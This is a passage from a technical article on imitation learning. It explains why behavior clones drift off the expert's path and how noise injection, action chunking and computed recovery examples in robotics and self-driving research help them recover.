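Suppose training can produce only two policies. Policy A drives exactly like the expert except in snow, which occurs in one drive in a thousand. In snow, it gives the expert's action a probability of 1 percent at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 99.8 percent at every step in all weather. The average loss per step is 0.0046 for A and 0.0020 for B, so training selects B. But B leaves the expert's path in 18 percent of 100-step drives and 86 percent of 1,000-step drives, while A does so in 0.1 percent of drives at either length.

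Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the clone can be worse than the best available policy by a factor proportional to the horizon, even when no policy gives any action a probability near zero. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different the whole runs of two policies are. One method avoids the factor but takes too much computation to use in practice. Any method that adds up a separate penalty for each step has the problem in the worst case. For one simple class of sequence models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

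A small network is a common reason for such a mismatch. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that querying the expert can reduce what the learner's network has to represent, provided the learner estimates how valuable actions are instead of copying the expert.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more extreme mismatch in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the demonstrations include failures but no slow, successful stacks.

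This is a thought experiment about matching whole attempts, and a robot that copies one movement at a time might not behave so perversely. But it identifies a problem that more demonstrations cannot solve, because the person has no reason to show the behavior the robot needs. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes a similar point using a tightrope that the expert can walk and the learner can't. It proves that a learner allowed to practice benefits from also starting in situations that good policies within its ability would reach.

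Missing information has a different effect. Suppose the driver passes a parked van on the left or the right, depending on something in her mirror that the clone's camera doesn't show. If she passes on each side half the time, a clone trained with the logarithmic loss learns to pick a side at random. A clone trained to minimize the squared error in the steering angle learns the average of the two angles, which steers it into the van.

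*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same for language models. A student that lacks some of its teacher's information can at best learn the teacher's behavior averaged over what that information might be. In the paper's experiments, the teacher had a reference solution and the student did not. Starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong, the teacher reached a correct answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. Starting from verified partial solutions, the teacher's advantage was only 4 percentage points. The reference solution therefore helped most where the model had to recover, but a student cannot copy a recovery that depends on a solution it hasn't seen.

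Robot engineers often create this mismatch on purpose. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes training a policy to copy an expert that has information the policy lacks, either the exact state of a simulator or readings from sensors too expensive for the final robot. One of its remedies is to smooth the expert's behavior before copying it, so that the behavior depends less on what the policy can't see.

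### Acting for several steps without looking

In some systems, action chunking is enough to stop a clone's errors from growing exponentially. The clone observes its situation, predicts the next several actions and carries them out before observing again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works without any new data if the system is stable when left alone.

Observing the state less often can keep errors from growing when the system is stable on its own. In the pair of systems A and B, the error grew because the clone kept canceling the effect that would have brought the system back to rest. During a chunk, the clone cannot respond to the error, so the system's own stability shrinks it. The clone may respond badly when it next observes the state, but if the chunk was long enough, the error has already shrunk by more than that response can enlarge it.

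As a simplified example, suppose an error shrinks by a tenth at each step and a bad response can multiply it by ten. A chunk of 22 steps is enough to offset that increase, since 0.9²² is just under one tenth. If a bad response could multiply the error by 100, 44 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a bad response can multiply the error.

The theorem requires that the system, without any controller, satisfy the exponential stability condition given earlier. The policies must also respond gradually to changes in the state, and each chunk must be one that a stable policy would produce in some simulated system, which need not resemble the real one. Under these conditions, the clone's squared error over a rollout is at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

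The guarantee applies only if the clone carries out the whole chunk before observing again, even if it predicts many actions at once. Zhang and colleagues tested this with policies trained on 100 demonstrations of a difficult robomimic task, in which a simulated robot hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks drastically improved the success rate, whereas predicting more actions had only a modest effect. The robot had complete information about its surroundings, so chunking was not merely making up for poor observations.

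Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a built-in controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs. A car that receives steering angles does not meet it, because a small uncorrected error in heading moves the car steadily away from the center of the lane. The robot's controller also stabilizes only the arm, so a fallen block stays where it fell. Chunking can keep a clone from making small errors worse, but it does not teach the clone to pick up the block.

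### Testing a clone for recovery

Repeated experiments by Spencer and colleagues show that a failing clone may only need better training. Gao and colleagues recommend checking the coverage of the data, the length of the history or chunks the policy uses, the training choices, and differences between training and use. If a larger network or longer training fixes the problem in ordinary runs, missing recovery data was probably not the main cause.

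The most direct test for covariate shift compares two error rates. Engineers first measure how often the clone disagrees with the expert on held-out demonstrations. They then let the clone act, record the situations it reaches and measure how often its actions differ from what the expert would do there. If both rates are high, the clone has not learned the task or cannot represent the expert's policy. A low rate on the demonstrations and a high one in the clone's own runs indicate covariate shift, as with the clone that never returned in the 100-step example.

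The second measurement is easy to make when the expert is a program but laborious when the expert is a person. It can also be too strict, because there may be several good ways back to the lane and the expert would use only one. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the clone completes the task.

Held-out error can be informative. In a Walker2d training run by Foster and colleagues, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the logarithmic loss on held-out data closely tracked the clone's reward. The squared error tracked reward less well, and some versions of the clone with nearly the same squared error earned very different rewards. But cloning works well on Walker2d, so this is weak evidence that the logarithmic loss would reveal a failure to recover.

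To test recovery itself, engineers can start the clone in disturbed positions. They might start the driving clone 10, 30 and 50 centimeters from the center of the lane, with the car pointing slightly the wrong way in some runs. They would record how often it returns to the center, how long that takes and how often it then completes the route. If possible, the expert should start from the same positions. Where she can't recover either, the clone's failure isn't evidence of a problem with its training. Engineers also need enough runs, because a clone that fails in all of 20 runs could still have a true recovery rate of almost 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

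Engineers also have to decide when to disturb the clone, because a nudge that is harmless at one moment can cause failure at another. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, find the dangerous moments automatically by keeping the clone fixed and training an opponent to cause failure through small changes to the clone's actions. They score each situation in the demonstrations by how much such a change raises the risk of failure. In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. Simpler measures, such as the distance to the hammer, did not single out this moment.

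Their score resembles the recoverability number u, but the clone stays in control after the change while the opponent keeps interfering, whereas u measures what happens if the expert takes over. The score is therefore closer to what an engineer wants to know about a particular clone. Computing it requires many additional runs, including failures, which are easier to tolerate in a simulator than on a real robot.

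Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, estimate recovery without running the robot each time. They use a learned model of the environment to predict the policy's next five steps from an unfamiliar situation. A second network then classifies whether any of the last three steps looks like expert behavior again. They developed the measure to choose where a robot should collect more data. Its weakness as a test of recovery is that the model's predictions are likely to be least accurate in the unfamiliar situations that matter most. Five steps may also be too few for some recoveries. The measure could help engineers choose which positions to test on the robot, but it can't replace that testing.

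### A clone that copies its own last action

A clone can also do well on held-out data but fail in use because it has mistaken a side effect of the expert's decisions for their cause, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine argue in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The best-known example is a clone that relies on its own previous action.

If a driver makes 20 decisions a second and switches between braking and accelerating once every five seconds, her action matches the previous one in 99 steps out of 100. A clone that always repeats the previous action would be right 99 percent of the time on held-out recordings. On the road, once it was braking, it would keep braking and never move again.

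The clone can do this without a direct record of its previous action if it receives several recent observations, from which it can work out what it just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines such clones and calls this the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) treats it as shortcut learning, in which a network finds an easy pattern that works on the training data and ignores the harder one its designers intended.

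Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that if the clone observes everything that influenced the expert, there is no hidden cause, and that with unlimited data from every situation, cloning would learn the right rule. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, and see it as covariate shift made worse by feedback. For example, if the clone brakes by mistake, its next input changes, which leads it to brake again. They accept that de Haan and colleagues would be right if something the clone can't observe had influenced the expert.

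The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides expect the clone to do well on recordings and badly on the road. The distinction matters to an engineer because the two failures need different treatment. Recordings of a car steering back from half a meter off center won't help a clone that stays stopped at a green light because it was stationary a moment ago.

The location of a failure helps identify its cause. Missing recovery data should cause trouble mainly in unfamiliar positions, but a copycat, which relies on its previous action or speed, can get stuck in the middle of its lane, in a scene that appears many times in the recordings. Engineers can also take an ordinary recorded scene and change only the previous action or speed that the clone receives. If the scene clearly calls for accelerating but the clone brakes when its previous action is changed to "brake", it is relying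 on the wrong cue.

A third check is to retrain the clone without its history. If this raises the held-out error but improves the rollouts, the clone was probably relying on misleading cues in the history. De Haan and colleagues consider it a sign of this problem when a clone given more information performs worse in use. The check is imperfect because some tasks require memory, and Spencer and colleagues note that past actions are often essential for smooth control. Bansal and colleagues used a milder version in a driving system described in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). They hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to use other cues.

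A clone can have both problems at once. For example, it might leave the lane because it keeps repeating an old steering angle, then fail to return because its training data has no examples of returning. Removing the misleading cue would make such departures rarer but would not add those examples.

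## Does disturbing the expert during demonstration teach recovery?

Engineers can obtain the off-center views that the driver's recordings lack by disturbing the car while she drives. Researchers call this noise injection, and it has four steps:

1. The driver chooses a steering angle.
2. A computer adds a small random amount to that angle, and the car executes the result.
3. The car drifts a little, and the driver steers back.
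4. The computer records each view with the angle she chose, leaving out the random amount.

Engineers then train the clone as usual. The driver stays in control throughout, whereas in DAgger the clone drives and she labels the situations it reaches.

### Which action to record

The disturbance is a mistake that the clone should not copy. Suppose the car is in the center of a straight road and the driver chooses a steering angle of 0 degrees. The computer adds 2 degrees to the left, the car ends up ten centimeters left of center, and she steers 1 degree to the right. If the computer records her choices, it correctly pairs the center with 0 degrees and the ten-centimeter drift with 1 degree right. If it records the executed angle, which includes the disturbance, it pairs the center with 2 degrees left, so the clone learns to leave the center.

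Disturbances to the left and right cancel out on average, but they may not in a small number of recordings. If the expert visits the center four times and is disturbed 2 degrees to the left on three visits and 2 degrees to the right on one, the average is 1 degree left, and a clone trained to minimize squared error will steer that way. More data would fix this clone's error, but a diffusion policy would still reproduce the disturbances because it learns the whole range of recorded actions.

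Engineers can keep the correction and leave out the mistake by recording the action the expert chose. A filter that accepts or rejects whole recordings can't separate the two. Adding noise to finished recordings without changing the actions doesn't achieve the same result either. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that such copies broaden the observations but contain no recovery actions.

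*PDP* (Truong, Piseno and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of demonstration on simulated human bodies, using programs as experts. In one task, the body had to keep walking for six seconds after a push. A clone trained on undisturbed runs succeeded 3.4 percent of the time. Disturbing the expert and recording the executed actions raised this to about 60 percent, and recording the actions the expert chose raised it to 100 percent. In a second task, following recorded human movements, the success rates were 68.8, 64.5 and 93.5 percent, in the same order.

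In the first task, the noise helped even with the wrong labels, probably because the undisturbed data contained only 14 distinct runs and any added variety was useful. In the second task, which had 3,626 examples, the noise helped only with the right labels.

### Fitting the noise to the clone's errors

Too little noise produces few corrections, and too much can make the task impossible even for the expert. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proposed choosing noise that resembles the errors the clone will make, so that the expert demonstrates how to recover from roughly the situations the clone will get into.

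Their argument starts from a bound on covariate shift. They measure how much the clone disagrees with the expert over a whole run, with each step contributing between 0 and 1. The bound concerns the gap between this total in the disturbed expert's runs and in the clone's own runs:

gap ≤ T √(D/2).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the disturbed expert's behavior predicts the clone's runs. If nobody disturbs an expert who always acts the same way, D is infinite as soon as the clone does something she never would. Noise gives every action some probability and can make D finite. (With continuous actions, strictly speaking, the clone's own actions must be slightly random too.)

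The bound is more useful for choosing the noise than as a guarantee. Suppose there are 100 steps and two possible actions, and the clone disagrees with the expert in 1 percent of the situations it reaches. The noise that minimizes D switches the expert's action 1 percent of the time, which matches the clone's error rate. D is then 5.6, which gives a bound of 167, but the gap cannot exceed 100.

For continuous actions, Laskey and colleagues use Gaussian noise. Its covariance matrix determines how strongly the noise disturbs each part of the action and which parts it tends to disturb together. Let d be the vector of differences between the clone's action and the expert's in one situation. The best covariance is the average over situations of d dᵀ, the matrix of products of every two entries of d. If the clone's steering is typically off by 2 degrees and its speed is nearly right, the noise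 mostly affects the steering.

In principle, this average should come from the final clone's own runs, but that clone doesn't exist until the data collection is over. DART therefore works in rounds:

1. The expert gives a batch of demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Engineers train a clone on all the demonstrations so far.
3. They compare the clone's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations and calculate a new covariance.
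4. They scale it up if they expect the clone to make larger errors in its own runs, and start the next round.

The covariance can capture that a robot errs more in some directions than in others. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017), in an article also titled *DART*, report that a bed-making robot had the most trouble judging where to grasp the sheet along the horizontal direction of the bed, so DART put more noise in that direction. With unfamiliar objects lying on the bed, the robot trained with DART covered 97 percent of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63 percent for plain cloning.

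### What DART achieved

In the main test with people, a robot had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other groceries aside. Four people with robotics experience each gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more for each method. The team calculated the noise once, after the first 10 demonstrations. It then tripled the variance in one version and multiplied it by six in another, which made a typical disturbance 1.7 or 2.4 times as large.

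Plain cloning succeeded in 49 percent of runs, DART with the smaller noise in 79 percent, and DART with the larger noise in 72 percent. A run counted as a success if the robot identified the bottle and cleared a path to it, since a preset motion did the grasping. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators, but with four people and 20 test runs per policy, the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The 30-point gain of the smaller noise over cloning is more convincing.

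The team also cloned programs that controlled four simulated bodies, Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They kept only 50 situation–action pairs from each demonstration to make learning harder. DART matched DAgger on all four tasks, while plain cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5 percent, whereas the unfinished policies that DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the expert.

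These tests also compared the clone's error in the expert's runs with its error in its own runs, which is the best comparison for identifying covariate shift. The two errors converged in all four tasks with DART, and more slowly with plain cloning. This supports the explanation that DART works by reducing the shift.

Undirected noise, which is equally strong in every part of the action, did poorly. Laskey and colleagues took this as a sign that the noise has to be tuned.

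### Why fixed, undirected noise can be enough

Eight years later, Zhang and colleagues proved that tuning the noise is often unnecessary. In their method, engineers choose one noise level and collect all the data before training. They add the noise to half of the demonstrations, equally in all directions.

The theorem requires an expert who can stabilize the system, in the exponential sense defined earlier, but the system may be unstable without her. The system, the expert and the clone must all be smooth, and the noise level σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Then

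error in the clone's rollout ≤ C × (T/σ²) × error on the mixed demonstrations,

where both errors are squared distances added up over all steps. The constant C depends on the system and not on the horizon, so the multiplier grows only in proportion to the horizon. This avoids the exponential growth described earlier for unstable systems.

The earlier systems A and B look identical as long as x is zero. Disturbing the action by 0.1 makes x equal to 0.1 at the next step. The two experts then correct in opposite directions, so one disturbed step is enough to tell the systems apart.

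An earlier guarantee, by Simchowitz and colleagues, required demonstrations that spread out in every direction. The guarantee by Zhang and colleagues requires much less spread because the noise enters through the actions, just as the clone's errors do. Random steering can push a car sideways or turn it, but it can't lift the car off the road. A clone's bad steering can't either, so the clone doesn't need examples of a car in the air.

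The noise causes larger deviations in some of the directions that actions can reach than in others. Suppose that under the expert's control, a deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step in one direction and by 90 percent in another. If the same noise keeps entering both, the typical deviation settles at 2.3 times the noise level in the first and 1.0 times in the second. The training data therefore contain the largest deviations in the directions where errors shrink most slowly, which is also where a clone's mistakes build up most. In directions where deviations stay small, the clone's errors compound slowly enough that the proof can ignore them.

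Zhang and colleagues calculate this spread with the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the lasting effects of all earlier disturbances. Engineers can use the method without calculating it, because the system turns undirected noise into the right pattern of deviations.

### Why some demonstrations should have no noise

If every demonstration has noise, the data may not show what the expert does when nothing is wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the expert moves to a target in one step and then stays there. With noise, she instead lands at a random point around the target at each step.

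When an action has many dimensions, adding noise rarely leaves it close to the target. Noise drawn uniformly from a six-dimensional ball lands within half the ball's radius of the center once in 64 draws, and in 17 dimensions about once in 131,000.

A clone could match the expert in every recorded situation and still act wrongly at the target, where it will spend most of its time. It would then drift from the target by a distance proportional to σ². More noisy demonstrations would hardly help, but a single demonstration without noise would expose the error.

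Engineers who use only noisy demonstrations therefore face a trade-off, because with weaker noise the policy drifts less but also learns less about recovery. Adding undisturbed demonstrations removes this trade-off, so engineers can safely use stronger noise as long as the expert can handle it.

The experiments support adding noise more clearly than they support mixing in undisturbed demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues tried noise levels from 0 to 1 with half the demonstrations undisturbed. Stronger noise gave better clones, up to a point, and the results were on par with DAgger and DART. With the noise level fixed at 0.5, the share of undisturbed demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. The drift is possible in theory, but it was not a serious problem on this task.

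The choice of label mattered far more. In a separate HalfCheetah test with only disturbed demonstrations, using the executed actions as labels failed badly at the highest noise level, while using the expert's chosen actions worked well.

On Humanoid, fixed noise worked reliably, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor early rollouts in DAgger and overly aggressive noise shaping in DART.

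They also tested noise on the robomimic tool-hanging task, with 50 demonstrations, half of them noisy. Noise helped there too when combined with action chunking, even though the controller already keeps the arm stable. Long chunks reduced the benefit. The expert's later actions in a chunk respond to disturbances that happen after the chunk begins, so the clone has to predict corrections to disturbances it can't foresee.

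Truong and colleagues also found that, at the same noise level, success after familiar pushes fell from 100 percent when the policy predicted one action to 6.5 percent when it predicted 12. They suspect that training gave too little weight to the immediate action. The policy made a new prediction at every step, so the drop was not caused by carrying out several actions without a new observation.

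### Was undirected noise bad, or just too strong?

Laskey and colleagues found that undirected noise worked poorly, while Zhang and colleagues found it reliable, probably mainly because the two teams used very different amounts. In the DART study, the undirected noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every motor command, on every task and in every round. HalfCheetah's commands range from −1 to 1 in the later tests, so noise of that size can be as large as the strongest possible command.

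The table gives the average squared size of a disturbance, added up over all motor commands.

| Noise | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskey and colleagues, undirected | 6 | 17 | Poor |
| Laskey and colleagues, random directions, high | 5 | 10 | Much worse than DART |
| Laskey and colleagues, random directions, medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | About as good as DART |
| Zhang and colleagues, undirected, strongest tested | 1 | 0.06 | Levels up to this matched or beat DART |

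The two middle rows come from an additional experiment in the DART paper that used random covariance matrices scaled to fixed noise levels. At the medium level, these random matrices did about as well as the tuned ones. At a hundredth of that level, they did badly. These results suggest that the amount of noise mattered much more than its direction.

The data mixtures differed too. The undirected baseline in the DART study added noise to all but the first demonstration, whereas Zhang and colleagues left half of their demonstrations without noise. On Humanoid, DART started with 50 ordinary demonstrations out of 200, so it had an advantage over the baseline apart from tuning. But the mixture made little difference on HalfCheetah, so the amount of noise is the better explanation.

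A noise level that works in one study may not work in another. On Humanoid, a squared size of 0.5 worked well for Laskey and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues stopped at about 0.06, the level at which the expert's falls cut the recorded time to about 80 percent of the maximum. The studies used different experts and simulator versions.

Engineers therefore have to find the right noise level for each task. Truong and colleagues tried four levels and tested the clones with pushes of unfamiliar timing, strength and direction. The success rate was 0 percent without noise, 75 percent at a level of 0.08, 90 percent at 0.12 and 83 percent at 0.16. A reasonable approach is to increase the noise until the expert begins to fail, then reduce it somewhat. DART provides a starting estimate when this search is impractical.

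That estimate can go wrong if the expert has several good options. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) points out that DART assumes a single best action in each situation. If a driver steers either 5 degrees left or 5 degrees right around a parked van, and the clone predicts the average, the clone is off by 5 degrees every time. DART would then add a lot of noise where the road is narrowest. Oh and colleagues avoid this by learning the separate options and the noise level together.

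### When the expert is a person

The theory assumes that noise changes the situations the expert encounters but not how she would act in them. This is true of a programmed expert, but a person may tire, slow down or start to overcorrect, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this.

Disturbances burden the operator more in long tasks. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation*, studied machines that an operator can switch between manual and automatic control. They warn that disturbing the switching as well as the manual control would increase the operator's mental load and could lead to dangerous mistakes. In their method, an automatic controller does the routine parts of the task, and the operator deals with noise only during the manual parts.

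Timing also matters. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that operators of a robot arm could hardly react when the disturbance changed direction too often. The researchers held each disturbance for five commands, which took half a second. Their random noise changed each command by up to 1.5 or 3 millimeters, depending on the task, so without correction the hand could move up to 7.5 or 15 millimeters off course along each axis.

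They compared this random noise with undisturbed demonstrations and with disturbances from a second policy trained during data collection. The table shows how often the resulting clones succeeded.

| Task | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a cable | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Removing a keycap | 63% | 69% | 72% |

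The standard errors are 3 to 9 percentage points, so random noise may have helped with the cable but made no clear difference elsewhere. The noise also almost always lowered the operators' own success rate. These results are much weaker than the ones from simulation, perhaps because people can give far fewer demonstrations than a program, and using them on unimportant disturbances leaves too few for the important ones. In the cube task, many of the corrections to random noise came after the robot had released the cubes and was moving away.

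The second policy adjusts the operator's commands within a fixed limit. It learns by trial and error to help the operator succeed, but it still creates disturbances because it starts out incompetent. Li and colleagues expect its later errors to resemble those of a policy trained on the same data. In the cube task, most of the corrections came while the operator was placing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen.

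The operators eventually succeeded more often with this policy than without it. The clones may therefore have improved because of both better demonstrations and more recovery data. Tests that start from a failure position would help separate the two effects, but none were reported.

Noise can also cause accidents. Randomly turning the wheel is harmless on an empty test track but too dangerous beside a ditch or in traffic. Li and colleagues left the gripper undisturbed because opening it at random usually makes the task fail. Zhang and colleagues caution that undirected noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Noise injection is still safer than letting a partly trained clone act, but it works best when mistakes do little harm and the expert can undo them.

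In simulation, these concerns mostly disappear, and several projects from 2026 use noise there. *SCRIPT* (2026) disturbs programs that control simulated humanoids and pairs the disturbed situations with the undisturbed actions. *Adaptor* (2026), which studies robots that assist a human operator, instead uses noise to imitate the varying habits of different operators. According to *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), other recent methods add noise to actions or observations to broaden a policy's experience before it continues to learn by trial and error.

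### Mistakes that small noise does not produce

A few degrees of steering noise during demonstrations will show the clone how to return from a drift, but not how to recover from a wrong exit, because the noise won't make the driver misread a sign. Similarly, wobbling a robot arm by a few millimeters will rarely make it drop a block, and will never make it misunderstand the instruction and put the block in the wrong bowl. Stronger noise would not help much with wrong exits or wrong bowls, since these mistakes consist of many sensible movements toward the wrong goal.

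Engineers have to stage such failures, which a program can do in simulation. *ARSTAG* (2026) displaces a simulated arm or makes it miss its grasp, then has the expert program plan a new way to finish. It trains the clone only on the successful continuations, not the induced mistake, following the same principle as recording the undisturbed action.

Staging failures on a real robot is slow because someone has to set up each failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the equipment. Ge and colleagues found that people demonstrating recoveries with their own hands produced about ten times as many usable examples per hour, although a robot can't copy those movements directly.

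Another option is to have a second person interfere during the demonstration. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person controlled a robot that put fruit on plates while another moved the fruit or the plate, or changed the instruction partway through. The first person had to adjust, and sometimes retried after missing a grasp. When an evaluator moved objects during testing, the policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded 88 percent of the time, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations always failed.

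That comparison overstates the effect of the interference. The ordinary demonstrations had kept the fruit near the middle of the table, and the policy trained on them also failed when the fruit lay elsewhere and nobody moved it. The new data covered more positions and table heights, which may explain much of the gain. Huang and colleagues saw their policy try again after closing its gripper on nothing, but they don't report how often. Each new demonstration took 40 seconds instead of 25 and required a second person.

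## Can recovery examples be made from demonstrations already recorded?

Engineers can often add recovery examples without asking the expert to drive again. They alter a recorded moment so that the car appears to be off course, compute an action that leads back, and train the clone on the pair. With noise injection, the driver shows how to steer back, but here a formula or a simulator has to supply the action, so any error in the calculation ends up in the training example.

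### Computing the steering angle

Suppose a recorded image shows the road from the center of a straight lane, with the driver steering straight ahead. An engineer alters the image so that the car appears to be half a meter to the left, still pointing along the road. The engineer then picks a point on the center line some distance ahead and computes the circular arc that leads there. If d is the offset and L the distance ahead, the arc's curvature (one divided by its radius) is

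2d / (L² + d²), or roughly 2d/L².

With d = 0.5 meters and L = 20 meters, the radius is 400 meters. In a car with 2.8 meters between its axles, the front wheels must turn about 0.4 degrees to the right, and the engineer labels the altered image with this angle. With L = 10 meters, the angle is 1.6 degrees. On a bend, the engineer adds the correction to the curvature the driver was already following.

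The label applies to only one image, so the car does not follow the 20-meter arc to its end, where it would cross the center at an angle of about 3 degrees. A moment later, the car is closer to the center and already points slightly toward it, so the same calculation gives a gentler correction. If the car recalculates continuously, its offset falls to about 25 centimeters after 20 meters and 3 centimeters after 40.

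This works only if the clone responds to the car's heading as well as its offset. A clone that ignored the heading would steer right until it reached the center, cross it at an angle, swing half a meter out on the other side, and then repeat the mistake in the other direction. The training data therefore need views from a car that points the wrong way as well as from one that is off-center.

### From shifted images to redrawn scenes

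ALVINN, the network that steered a van around 1990, was trained on both recorded and altered camera images. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that software made 14 more images from each recorded one by shifting it left or right in steps of 25 centimeters, and adjusted the driver's steering direction for each. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road not used in training. Pomerleau reports no comparison with a network trained without the shifted images.

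Shifting an image this way is easy if the road is flat. If the camera is 1.5 meters above the road, moving it half a meter sideways shifts each point on the road by a third of its distance below the horizon in the image. A point 90 pixels below the horizon moves 30 pixels, and one 30 pixels below it moves 10. The calculation is wrong for anything above the road surface. The base of a lamppost moves but its top doesn't, so the post appears to lean.

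NVIDIA reduced this distortion by recording some of the off-center views with real cameras. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, mounted three cameras behind the windshield and used the left and right ones to show what the center camera would see if the car had drifted. They computed the views for other shifts and for all rotations with the flat-road method. They labeled each shifted or rotated view with the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

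At 36 kilometers per hour, the car travels 20 meters in two seconds. To arrive pointing along the road, it has to steer one way and then the other. A simple S-shaped path that corrects a sideways offset d over a distance L starts with a curvature of 6d/L², three times that of the circular arc. Two sensible formulas can therefore give quite different labels for the same image. Either can work, because the car can correct its steering again when the next image arrives a moment later.

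The NVIDIA car steered itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical local drive, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. The 2016 study did not test a car trained without the altered images, but Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a similar, earlier test in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. A small wheeled robot trained with only shifted views followed a path for a few tens of meters before drifting off. The researchers suspected that it could not recover when it pointed in the wrong direction. When they added rotated views with matching corrections, the robot could follow the path. This result matches what the geometry predicts, but it comes from one robot on one path, with no counts of success and failure.

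NVIDIA's simulator created its test images with the same transformation used for the training images. A clone that relied on leaning lampposts to detect an offset could therefore pass in the simulator and fail on the road. The 2020 report describes a case in which optimizing results in simulation made real driving worse, although this could have had other causes.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided distorted images by giving the network a map-like drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the route and other vehicles as boxes. A computer can redraw such a scene exactly from any position. The team, at the self-driving company Waymo, altered recorded drives as follows:

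1. They took a short stretch of a recorded path and moved its midpoint by up to half a meter along each axis.
2. They turned the car's heading at that point by up to 60 degrees.
3. They fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the altered midpoint and the original end, and discarded curves that were too sharp to drive.

The midpoint is the car's present position. The network receives the first half of the curve as the car's past and learns to produce the second half, which returns to the lane. The drift is only in the input, so the network does not learn to copy it. The altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, to keep the network from learning to drive oddly.

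Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added penalties for collisions and for driving off the road, which ordinary demonstrations would almost never have triggered. In the final version, they switched off the copying objective for a random half of the examples, so the network learned from those examples through the penalties alone.

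They compared versions of the system in 20 simulated runs that began off center, with the car pointing the wrong way before a curve. The plain clone recovered in none of them, although it had trained on about 60 days of recorded driving. Every version that trained on altered paths recovered in at least the 10 slower runs. The two versions that combined the penalties with less copying recovered in all 20. This is direct evidence that computed examples can teach recovery, at least from the kind of displacement used in training.

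The recovery examples did not teach the model everything it needed. When a parked car blocked part of the lane, every version except the final one hit it about half the time. The final version hit it in 10 percent of runs, including some that began too fast for any driver to avoid the car. However, the plain clone predicted ordinary held-out recordings more accurately than the final version did, so lower held-out error again went with worse driving.

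### Rendering what the cameras would have seen

Newer driving systems use camera images again, because software can now reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from a new position. Li and colleagues describe a system, SimScale, that moves the car off its recorded path, renders the view from each of the car's cameras, and trains on these images along with real ones. Better rendering keeps objects such as lampposts from looking distorted, but engineers still have to work out what the car should do from the new position.

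A rendered view may also require no correction. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes VR-Drive, which trains on views from randomly chosen camera positions so that the system still works when the cameras are mounted differently. A well-centered car should drive straight on even if its camera is mounted half a meter farther left, but a car that is itself half a meter too far left should steer back. The two images can be nearly identical, so a network can't learn both responses unless it also has the camera's position on the car.

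Other projects use altered paths to train a model that evaluates plans instead of one that drives. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes nearly 10.9 million altered versions of expert paths, with sideways shifts, changes of speed and forced collisions, which help a model learn to improve rough plans. Li and colleagues move recorded paths toward the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead, then train a network to choose among a planner's proposals. This added 0.3 to 0.4 points to driving scores of about 90. Labels for evaluation are easier to get, because a simulator can check whether a path breaks a rule without computing the best way back. But an evaluator can only choose a recovery that the planner has proposed.

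### Leaving the way back open

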